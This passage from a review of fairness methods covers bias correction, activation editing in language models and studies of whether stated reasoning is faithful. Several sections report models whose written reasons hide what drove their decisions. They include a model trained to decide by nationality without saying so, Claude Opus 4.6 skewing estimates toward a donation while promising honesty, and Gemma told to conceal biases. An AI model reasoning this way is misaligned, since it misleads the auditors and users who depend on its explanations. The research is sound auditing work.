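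If the model refuses a woman partly because of her gender, the correction adds a man with the same record and the same refusal to the training data. This weakens the link between gender and the label, but it does so by adding a refused man rather than an approved woman. The user also sees the fairness measures after each retraining and can tell if a correction has made them worse.

Heidrich and colleagues tested the method on the same bank data that Pradhan and colleagues used, but looked at gender. They started with 550 labeled records, ran 100 rounds and tested the model on 300 other people. The table compares their results with those of an ordinary random forest and of Kamiran and Calders's reweighting method.

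| | Ordinary | FairCaipi | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 0.089 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| True positive rate gap | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.124 |
| False positive rate gap | 0.262 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 76% | 72% |

Reweighting removed the demographic parity gap, as it is designed to do, but more than doubled the gap in true positive rates. FairCaipi reduced all three gaps by about 40% to 50% and slightly improved accuracy. However, the user corrected an explanation in only about 30 of the 100 rounds. In about 35 others, the user corrected a label, so some of the improvement may come from the newly labeled records.

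The experiment used a program instead of a human user. The program always gave the correct label and flagged every explanation in which gender contributed in the biased direction by more than a small threshold. Real users could miss some of these explanations or disagree about them, and 100 rounds would take them a long time.

Heidrich and colleagues also doubt that the method can correct indirect bias. If the model uses job tenure as a proxy for gender, the explanation lists job tenure, and the user has to know that tenure is linked to gender to object. Even if the user objects, the added copies change only the recorded gender. The man in the copy has the same short job tenure and refusal as the woman, so the copy strengthens the link between short tenure and refusal.

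## Finding and removing demographic information inside language models

A language model reads job or loan applications as text, so a developer can't delete a gender column, and hiding names leaves other clues to the applicant's gender. But anyone with access to the model's weights can inspect the intermediate results of its calculation and change them while it runs.

### Activations, layers and concept directions

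A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its activation. The model's layers, one after another, update every token's activation with information from earlier tokens. By the end, the last token's activation reflects the whole application, and the model uses that activation to compute its answer. Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, has 18 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers.

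To find a concept direction, researchers run the model on two groups of texts, average each group's activations at some layer, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and a lender's model has average activations of (4, 7) on applications with typically white names and (1, 3) on the same applications with typically Black names. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction u = (0.6, 0.8).

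An activation's projection measures how far it lies along this direction. For the activation (8, 4), the projection is 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 8. The two group averages have projections of 8 and 3.

### From word embeddings to linear erasure

The idea comes from research on gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding trained on Google News articles. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one word's list from the other's. A single direction accounted for most of the variation among these differences. Of the occupations they compared on the axis between "she" and "he", homemaker, nurse and receptionist were closest to "she", and maestro, skipper and protege were closest to "he".

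To correct this, they set the gender projection of neutral words to zero. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally close to both.

Most of the gender information remained after the correction. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) point out in *Lipstick on a Pig* that "nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he" but is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". They trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested how well it predicted the original gender association of 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 98.3% before the correction and 88.9% afterwards.

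*LEACE* (2023) shows exactly when a concept, such as demographic group, cannot be predicted from a model's activations by linear classifiers, which use a weighted sum of their inputs. These classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activation. The method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible.

One test of the method used activations from BERT, an older language model, to predict people's professions from short biographies. Erasing gender information from the activations reduced the typical gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the profession classifier to the edited activations raised the gap to 0.158.

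One reason this can happen is that the guarantee covers overall averages, while a true positive rate is calculated within one profession. Suppose half of the men and half of the women are surgeons and the rest are nurses. One number in the activation is 1 for male surgeons and female nurses, and 0 for female surgeons and male nurses. Both genders average 0.5, so the guarantee holds, yet among surgeons this number reveals everyone's gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes erasure across all the data from erasure within each category of the task. It adds that even with equal averages, a linear score can rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance.

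### Editing a model that screens résumés

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied concept directions to hiring. They first repeated the usual paired-résumé test, changing only the names and pronouns on real résumés from IT workers. Each prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. When the prompts gave little other context, four open-weight models showed racial gaps of less than two percentage points.

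The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The instructions against discrimination stayed the same, but interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points. With a description of Meta, Mistral Small's racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points, and three commercial models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

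Wherever gaps appeared, they favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but deleting it left gaps of similar size. Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the researchers added the demand for top candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

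To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of the four open-weight models:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios whose names or wording indicate race or gender, and average each group's activations at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers that vary widely do not dominate, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
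3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' average projections.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move the projection of every activation v to b, at every token and in every layer:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

They do this for race and gender together. In the earlier example, which leaves out the division by standard deviations, b is (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5. Suppose the same application produces the activation (8, 4) with a white name and (5, 0) with a Black name. Their projections are 8 and 3, so the edit subtracts 2.5u from the first and adds 2.5u to the second. Both become (6.5, 2), so the later layers receive the same input for both versions.

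Setting the projection to zero would also make them identical. Karvonen and Marks tried this, and it worked for two models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Zero can be well outside the range of projections a model normally produces, whereas the midpoint is between the two groups.

Moving projections to the midpoint brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point. The table shows the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on the share of all candidates that each model would interview in the realistic setting.

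| | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of general ability was small except in Gemma-3 12B, whose interview rate also rose by 13.5 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this cannot explain so large a rise. If two groups of equal size start 12 points apart and both end up at a rate between the two, the overall rate moves by at most 6 points, so the edit must have affected something besides the gap. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, no model's interview rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

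### Clues other than names

Karvonen and Marks tested a clue to race that remains when names are hidden. They removed the names and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or one in the same two cities with mostly white students (Georgetown or Emory). The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges. The racial gaps reached 7.6 points across this test and another with a description of General Motors, and the edit reduced most of them to below 2.5 points.

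Karvonen and Marks computed the race direction from other texts, which did not use these colleges to signal race. This suggests that the direction captures something more general than names. They acknowledge that the colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus, but treat the success of the race edit as their best evidence that the models were responding to race.

An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, generalized less well. They looked for a set of directions that together carry race (500 in Gemma 2B). They trained a search for directions along which copying the activation from one applicant to another would change the decision in the same way as swapping their names. This worked in 74% to 85% of cases. Replacing each applicant's values along these directions with the average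 over all races reduced the bias by 37% to 57%, but the correction could fail when the researchers changed the prompt format.

Karvonen and Marks's method may have generalized better because they edited every layer and token. But they also used larger models, and neither paper compared the two methods directly.

Gemma 2B favored white and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones, so the direction of the gap can differ between language models. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) links this direction to alignment, the training stage that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text. In the models it examined, alignment shifted the internal representations of race and gender toward higher chances of being hired, and the representation of disability toward lower ones. Female and Black candidates gained an advantage,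 and disabled candidates were at a disadvantage.

### Equal mortgage decisions, different activations

A model can also make equal decisions while its activations differ by race. In a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, county, loan amount and ratio of loan to property value, but one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name.

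The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It made different decisions in only 22 pairs, favoring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

Tripathy and Buckmann then subtracted the average activation for white names from the average for Black names at each of the model's 48 layers. They used the last token, where the model gives its decision. The length of this difference grew from almost nothing to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then dropped to about 8 in the last. They interpret this as a racial signal that the model amplifies and then suppresses before it answers.

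The difference was about 1% of the size of the activations in both layer 24 and layer 46, so a general increase in activation size accounted for much of its growth between those layers.

To find out whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations, a technique called steering:

h′ = h + αμ

Here h is the activation, μ is the average difference between Black and white names, and α sets how strongly h is pushed. A negative α pushes it toward the white average. The test used 100 new pairs, in which the model approved 32 applicants with white names and 31 with Black names. In layers 18 to 24, pushing the activations for the 32 approved white applicants toward the Black average with α = 40 turned almost all the approvals into denials. Pushing the activations for denied Black applicants toward the white average produced few approvals.

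A push of this strength is 40 times the average difference between the groups. If that difference is about 1% of an activation, the push is about 40% of the activation, far more than a change of name would cause. The experiment shows that moving an activation far enough in this direction can reverse a decision, but not that an ordinary application ever moves one that far.

The experiment included a comparison with pairs of names from the same racial group. Differences computed from those pairs reversed far fewer decisions, which suggests that race mattered and not just the change of name. But these differences were also much shorter, so multiplying them by the same α produced a smaller change. Scaling all the differences to equal length would separate the effect of direction from that of size.

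The same problem affects another of their tests, in which they took the difference from a late layer and added it at layer 24. With the difference from layer 46, α = 10 was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the late layers still carry a racial signal relevant to the decision, although adding it at those layers has little effect. But the late difference is longer than the one from layer 24, so its length may explain part of its greater effect.

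The direction of the one-sided effect was not consistent across models. In Qwen2.5, which also made equal decisions, steering worked best on applicants with Black names and in later layers. In Llama 3.1, steering disrupted the output so much that the model often failed to give a valid answer. These results make it hard to interpret the pattern in Gemma-3 as a hidden prejudice that language models generally learn.

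### Whether an unused difference counts as bias

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that equal outputs are not enough, because an association that has no effect on ordinary decisions could still affect others. The hiring experiments support this concern without any steering, since the same models that treated candidates almost equally in a short prompt treated them differently once the prompt described a real company.

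*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different task. The researchers asked a model questions related to various professions, with the user mentioning a demographic characteristic and sometimes an occupation. They then measured the model's internal representation of the user's expertise and compared it with its answers. They concluded that tests of outputs underestimate the demographic associations inside a model, and that these associations influence its behavior in other tasks.

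*Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) takes the opposite view, that representations of demographic attributes such as race are "not inherently problematic" and that bias arises from how a model uses them for a particular task. A model has to distinguish between names to address a letter correctly, so some difference in its activations is unavoidable. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether developers should eliminate demographic representations, which may support legitimate personalization or help with related tasks.

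Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, measured the two things separately in two models that grade spoken English tests. One, based on BERT, processes only a transcript, while the other, based on the speech recognition model Whisper, also processes the recording. For each attribute, they trained a linear classifier to separate speakers with it from those without it, and used the classifier's weights as the concept direction. The classifier's accuracy shows whether the grader encodes the attribute.

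To measure influence, they compared the concept direction with the gradient, the direction in which the predicted grade rises fastest:

sensitivity = 1 − cos(angle between the two directions)

A value of 1 means moving along the concept direction does not change the grade. A value below 1 means the move raises the grade, and a value above 1 means the move lowers it. In the table, accuracy gives equal weight to speakers with and without the attribute, so guessing scores 50%. The last column, added here as a rough comparison, is 1/√n for an activation of n numbers. This is how far from 1 the value for a random direction would typically fall.

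| Grader and attribute | Numbers in activation | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Random distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, female | 2,048 | 85.0% | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Whisper, Dutch speaker | 2,048 | 88.5% | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| BERT, earlier layer, Dutch speaker | 600 | 66.2% | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| BERT, later layer, Dutch speaker | 20 | 65.6% | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The Whisper grader clearly encodes gender, which is easy to hear in a voice, but the gender direction affects its grades no more than a random direction would. This is good evidence that a model can represent an attribute without using it.

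The figures for Dutch speakers are harder to interpret. Labroo and colleagues report that the BERT grader's sensitivity becomes stronger between its two layers, with the value moving from 0.91 to 0.52. But random directions also give values further from 1 when activation vectors are shorter, and compared with random directions, the two values are about equally strong. Human examiners also gave Dutch speakers grades that were 0.82 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 6, so the grader may be responding to better English.

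An auditor who finds a difference inside the model therefore has reason to test more decisions, using different prompts and different clues to group membership. Unless a decision or score also changes, the difference does not show that the model has treated anyone worse.

### Sparse autoencoders

A concept direction can mix several concepts. If a model associates being Black with living in a city, the difference between its activations for two groups of names may reflect both. Models also represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap.

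A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to pull these concepts apart. It rewrites each activation h as a longer list z, in which only a few numbers are not zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = the K largest values of ReLU(Wh + b), with the rest set to zero

ĥ = Vz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, b, V and c until ĥ is as close as possible to h. For the BERT grader's later layer, Labroo and colleagues turned 20 numbers into 80, of which at most 16 could be active at once. Each number in z is called a feature, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

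Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a feature for race in two Gemma-2 models. They ran the models on hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned the patient's race, and looked for the features that best predicted it. The most predictive feature responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When they increased this feature, the share of patients the models classified as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a corresponding feature for white patients changed the share by no more than 9 points.

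Removing the feature reduced bias in a simple task. When the researchers asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%. In more realistic tasks, such as assessing risk from a patient's notes, removing the feature did not reliably reduce bias.

Tripathy and Buckmann could not find such a feature in their mortgage model. They applied ready-made sparse autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, to four layers of Gemma-3. They then ranked the features by how strongly they varied with the race suggested by the name, after accounting for income, credit score and the other details. None of the top features had a meaning related to race.

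They suggest that race may be spread over many features, or that the autoencoders were too small to isolate it. *Tracing the Latent Threads* found that models distribute racial and ethnic concepts across many internal units, which supports the first explanation. The input may also matter, since hospital notes contain explicit words and medical conditions that a feature can respond to, while the mortgage applications signaled race only through a name. An auditor who finds no feature for race in a list of features therefore cannot conclude that the model ignores race.

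A sparse autoencoder can make an attribute easier to find while hiding the attribute's influence. Labroo and colleagues repeated their analysis by training the classifiers on z and converting the resulting directions back into ordinary activations. The classifiers separated the groups better and, in some layers, recovered attributes that had previously been impossible to recover. But for Dutch speakers, the sensitivity in the BERT grader's later layer rose from 0.52 to 0.92, where 1 indicates no influence. It rose from 0.91 to 0.98 in the earlier layer and stayed at 0.96 in the Whisper layer with 2,048 numbers.

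The grader itself had not changed, so an auditor who used only the sparse autoencoder would have mostly missed an influence that the direct method detected. Labroo and colleagues explain that training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding activations, not for preserving the directions that affect the grade. They propose also training it to reproduce the grader's scores.

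## Whether a language model's stated reasons reveal its bias

An auditor needs a model's weights to inspect its activations, and the developers of most leading commercial models keep the weights private. Reading a model's stated reasons doesn't require the weights. A lender can ask a language model to think through each application before deciding, and the model will write a few paragraphs about income, debts and credit history. Anyone can then read those paragraphs to check whether they mention the applicant's race or sex.

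This check works only if the stated reasons are faithful, meaning that they match what caused the decision. Suppose a model refuses a woman a loan and cites only her debts. That explanation is unfaithful if lower debts would not have changed the decision, or if a different sex would have. An auditor can test for both problems by altering the application, as in the name-switching experiments, and comparing the effect with the stated reasons.

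### Stereotyped answers justified by other reasons

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that models can justify an answer with evidence from the question when the answer really depends on social bias. Turpin and colleagues adapted 2,592 questions from a social bias benchmark (count from *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, 2026). Each question describes two people or groups who differ in one demographic attribute, and the description doesn't contain enough information to answer it. One example is who is incompetent. The researchers added weak evidence, such as what each person was doing, that made one answer or the other slightly more plausible, and models could cite this evidence in their explanations. In a separate test without demographic attributes, reordering multiple-choice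 options changed up to 36% of answers (*CoT Is Not Explainability*, 2025).

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example of the same problem in *Walk the Talk?*. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, repeated the question 100 times, and then swapped the candidates' sexes.

| | Original question | Sexes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A, aged 54, intelligent and compassionate | Man, chosen 26% | Woman, chosen 70% |
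| Candidate B, aged 26, helpful and good at solving problems | Woman, chosen 74% | Man, chosen 30% |
| Explanations citing traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanations citing age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanations citing gender | 0% | 0% |

The model preferred whichever candidate was a woman. One explanation for choosing the younger woman cited her problem-solving skills, and one for choosing the older woman cited her greater experience. Each explanation sounds reasonable to someone who sees only one version of the question.

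Matton and colleagues measure faithfulness as the correlation between how much each fact in a question affects a model's answers and how often the model's explanations cite it. On 30 of Turpin's questions, this correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, with wide margins of error.

GPT-3.5 had the highest score, but its explanations omitted the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's explanations more often omitted the effect of what looked like safety training. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose, explaining that the evidence was ambiguous. When the question left out the men's incomes, GPT-4o often chose the one who had asked for help, although the evidence was just as ambiguous. When an explanation omits the influence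 of demographic information, that influence can therefore reflect caution rather than prejudice.

### A model trained to decide by nationality

Researchers can also train a model to use a known reason and see whether it states that reason. *Do models say what they learn*, a preliminary study, trained a small language model to approve every Canadian loan applicant and refuse every American, using reinforcement learning that rewarded these decisions regardless of the reasons the model wrote. The trained model followed this rule in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases but never gave nationality as a reason. "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, usually in a summary of the application, so a search for these words would not have shown how the model decided.

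In one pair, the applicants were identical except for nationality, and both spent $1,090 a year more than they earned. The model called this shortfall too small to be a major concern when the applicant was Canadian, but described a high risk of default when the applicant was American.

The reasoning still affected the decision. The researchers took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application, kept the written reasoning and asked for a new decision. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same, partly because the reasoning often ended with a judgment about repayment. When the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model rewrite it, only about 37% of the decisions stayed the same. So even if an auditor shows that a decision follows from the written reasoning, they still have to find out what shaped that reasoning.

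### Searching for factors the reasoning leaves out

These tests started from an attribute that the researchers had chosen. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for attributes that nobody has named in advance. They call a factor an unverbalized bias if changing it shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would explain, and the model cites it in at most 30% of the pairs whose decision changed. Merely repeating a fact from the application does not count as citing it. The search has five steps:

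1. Sort the applications into ten groups of similar ones and show three from each to a language model, which proposes factors that might sway a biased reader. It does not see the tested model's answers.
2. Have another model write two versions of each application for each factor, one that emphasizes the factor and one that removes or reverses it. Drop factors whose pairs often differ in other relevant ways.
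3. Run the tested model on the original applications and drop any factor that it cites in more than 30% of its responses.
4. Run it on the pairs, beginning with about 200 and doubling the number at each stage. Drop any factor that it cites in more than 30% of the pairs whose decision changed.
5. Test whether the changed decisions favor one version significantly more often than the other.

Suppose a model decides 1,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's religion. In 880 pairs it makes the same decision on both versions. In 80 it approves only the minority-religion version, and in 40 only the majority-religion version, so the approval rate is four points higher for the minority. If religion had no effect, the 120 changed decisions should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

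(80 − 40)² / (80 + 40) = 13.3

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 0.03% of the time. Testing many factors at the usual 5% level will produce some effects by luck, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the 5% by the number of factors tested. For Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, 84 factors remained after step 3, so the limit is 0.06% and the example would pass.

### Loans, jobs and university places

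Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 artificial loan applications and 1,500 artificial university applications. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The search produced 52 findings, with effects of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and an average of 3.4. Several findings overlap because the search tested gender and race in more than one way. The table gives examples.

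| Model and task | Favored version | Effect, in points | How often cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal tone | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, loans | Flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Female | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | Fluent Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |

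All the gender effects favored women and all the race effects favored minorities, the same direction that Karvonen and Marks found in hiring. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they did not test this.

In the religion case, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 7.0). One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. Claude treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other, and neither response cited religion. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of all the responses in which the decision changed.

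A single pair is weak evidence because these models answer with some randomness and might decide the same application differently on a second try. Randomness also lowers the citation rate. In the example with 1,000 pairs, chance could account for 80 of the 120 changed decisions, 40 in each direction. A model that cited religion in all of the other 40 pairs would have a citation rate of only 33%. With a weaker effect, even a model that cited religion every time it mattered could fall below the 30% limit. In the real case, the size and significance of the effect imply that religion caused at least a quarter of the changed decisions. A citation rate of 12.4% therefore means that Claude failed to mention religion in at least about half of the decisions that religion changed.

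Only 35 of the 52 findings have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, although all 52 passed a stricter significance test. The interval method treats the two versions as separate groups of applicants, which makes the intervals too wide for matched pairs.

### Factors the models did mention

The search dropped most of the proposed factors because the models cited them in their reasoning. Of the 152 factors for Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, it dropped 127 for this reason and 22 because they had no significant effect, leaving three. In one hiring test, moving a candidate's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised the interview rate by 20 points, and the model cited location whenever its decision changed. An auditor who reads the reasoning will therefore find many of the factors that matter.

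Whether a model cites a factor can depend on the task. Good English raised loan approval rates by two to five points in three models, but the models rarely cited it. In a follow-up test on hiring, good English had an effect of 21.5 points, and the tested model cited it in 79% of responses.

The search can also drop a factor when the stated reasons are misleading, because Arcuschin and colleagues count even a remark that race is "not a factor" as citing race. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unverbalized biases partly because its responses mentioned race so often. In admissions, 67.5% of its ordinary responses cited one race-related factor, compared with 6.0% of GPT-4.1's, and they treated diversity as an advantage. In loan decisions, its responses sometimes noted an applicant's background and described it as irrelevant. If a model favored a group but its responses regularly denied this, the search would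 discard the factor as already mentioned.

### How much a finding proves

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. For example, an employer may have good reason to value fluent Spanish. But Spanish can also signal ethnicity, so the researchers tried other languages on four models, with 200 pairs per language. Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had almost no effect. This suggests the models were responding partly to ethnicity, although the samples were small and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests.

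Altered applications can also differ in more than the intended factor. Longer résumés, for instance, listed more achievements. A quality check removed 235 of the 556 factors for such problems, but some flawed pairs may have passed.

To test the search, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favor certain applicants and hide the reason. The search found 34 of 40 hidden biases. It missed the other six because the language model that checked Gemma's reasoning mistook ordinary financial arguments for mentions of the factor behind the bias. The search correctly filtered out all 40 biases that Gemma had been told to state openly.

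A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence. Five runs on the same loan data with Gemma 3 12B all found a gender effect, but only two found an effect of minority ethnicity. The search also tests only the factors that a language model proposes.

### Newer models

The seven models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, with an ordinary model built on the same base, and found no sign that QwQ-32B stated its reasons more fully. On loan applications, each of the two models had three unverbalized biases and cited about 97% of the factors that significantly affected its decisions.

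*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for bias from their own values rather than demographic bias. In one task, the user asks for an accurate estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and adds that a good cause will receive a donation if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold. In one run, the good cause would receive the donation if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated at most 40 million. Its estimates went from 54 million to 48, 41 and then 36 million, while its reasoning contained repeated promises to answer honestly. Qwen models also showed a bias, but often explained it.

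Betley and colleagues count denials separately, which avoids the problem with Grok's disclaimers. For most commercial models, they could read only a summary of the reasoning, as an outside auditor would. They say that older tests, which plant a hint in the question and check whether the model reports using it, are often less informative for recent models because these models ignore the hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to such tests because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

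Reasoning can also change the size of a bias. On income, reoffending and credit data, *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) found that reasoning removed some differences between matched cases but created others about five times as large per pair. The researchers warn against assuming that a model is fair because it appears to deliberate.

Biased reasoning is a useful sign that a language model's output is biased, but unbiased reasoning is a less reliable sign that the output is fair. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) examined programs that language models wrote to make decisions about people, and found that bias in the reasoning was strongly associated with bias in the code. But in one example, the code added a point to the score of any applicant who was male or from a minority, even though the reasoning included a warning against disadvantaging certain groups.

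## Whether explanations help people notice and correct unfair decisions

An accurate explanation of a model can still be useless to the person reading it. Much of the field assumes that someone who sees the reasons for a decision can tell whether those reasons are fair. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe checking a model's reasoning as a popular fallback when formal criteria are incomplete.

Showing the lender's loan officers an explanation with each of the model's recommendations might change how fair they think the model is, how well they can tell a fair model from an unfair one, and how fairly they treat applicants. Experiments have found that any of these can change without the others.

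### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations by how closely they resemble real use. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task. At a lender, for example, loan officers would decide on actual applications with and without explanations, and researchers would measure whether the explanations reduced discrimination. Researchers should also compare the results with how well explanations written by people help others do the same task.

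In human-grounded evaluation, people who need not be experts do a simplified task, such as reading an explanation and trying to predict the model's output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure, such as the number of inputs in an explanation, as a stand-in for the explanation's quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally-grounded evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the kind of model or explanation is useful.

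Many of the tests in earlier sections involved no people. Balagopalan and colleagues measured how closely explanations match a model, and the FairCaipi experiment used a program in place of a user. The experiments below involved people, but they were members of the public rather than judges or recruiters.

### How explanations affect the feeling of fairness

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) compared four styles of explanation in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. The examples in the table are for a refused loan.

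| Style | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | How much each input counted | Existing debts counted strongly against you |
| Counterfactual | A change that would reverse the decision | You would have qualified with $2,000 more income |
| Case-based | A similar person from the training data | A past borrower much like you defaulted |
| Demographic | Outcomes for people in the same categories | 30% of borrowers in your age group defaulted |

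In the first online experiment, 325 people in Britain read 12 invented cases in which a computer had, for example, refused someone a loan or frozen their bank account. Each participant saw either the same style of explanation in every case or no explanation, and rated statements such as "The decision-making process was fair" from 1 to 5. The style of explanation generally made no significant difference to the ratings.

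In the second, 65 people read about applicants turned down by four lenders or insurers, each of which explained its decision in a different style. This time the style did matter, and participants consistently rated the process as less fair with a case-based explanation than with a counterfactual one. Interviews with 19 other people suggest why. One interviewee approved of telling a refused applicant that a smaller loan would have been possible, but objected to denying an employee a promotion because a similar colleague had performed badly.

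No real model made these decisions, so the ratings could not be right or wrong. But the second experiment shows that a lender could make a refusal seem fairer by explaining it differently, at least to people who compare several explanations.

Other studies have found that perceived fairness can depend on things unrelated to how a model works. According to Deck and colleagues, one study found that perceived fairness depended mainly on whether the outcome was favorable. In another, explanations raised trust and perceived fairness even when the scenario suggested that the model was unfair. Explanations can also lower perceived fairness by revealing something people object to. Deck and colleagues therefore argue that the goal should often be for people to see a system as fair only if it is.

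### Telling a fair model from an unfair one

To test whether people's perceptions of fairness are appropriate, researchers need models that differ in fairness. For *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge, Liao and colleagues trained two models to predict reoffending from the Broward County records, one on the raw data and the other on data altered to reduce racial bias. The weight on race was 0.177 in the first model and −0.036 in the second, where zero means no effect. Both models were about 67% accurate.

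The researchers recruited 160 American crowdworkers and showed each person one model and one of the four explanation styles. Each participant rated, from 1 to 7, how fairly the software had made its prediction about each of six defendants. For two of the six, changing the recorded race would have reversed the raw model's prediction.

On average, participants rated the raw model as less fair than the corrected one, and the two race-dependent cases as less fair than the other four. The difference between the race-dependent cases and the others was larger with counterfactual explanations than with a list of the model's weights. The counterfactual explanation of a race-dependent case stated outright that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction.

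Race decided the raw model's prediction for only 23 of about 1,000 defendants in the test data, but the researchers deliberately included two such cases in every set of six. Someone who read six randomly chosen explanations would have about a 13% chance of seeing at least one.

Participants also disagreed about what counts as unfair. A third of them considered it fair or neutral to use race in predicting crime, and this group did not rate the raw model as less fair. Dodge and colleagues asked for these views after the ratings, so judging the cases may have influenced participants' answers. Still, the result suggests that people can read an explanation correctly and reach different conclusions about fairness.

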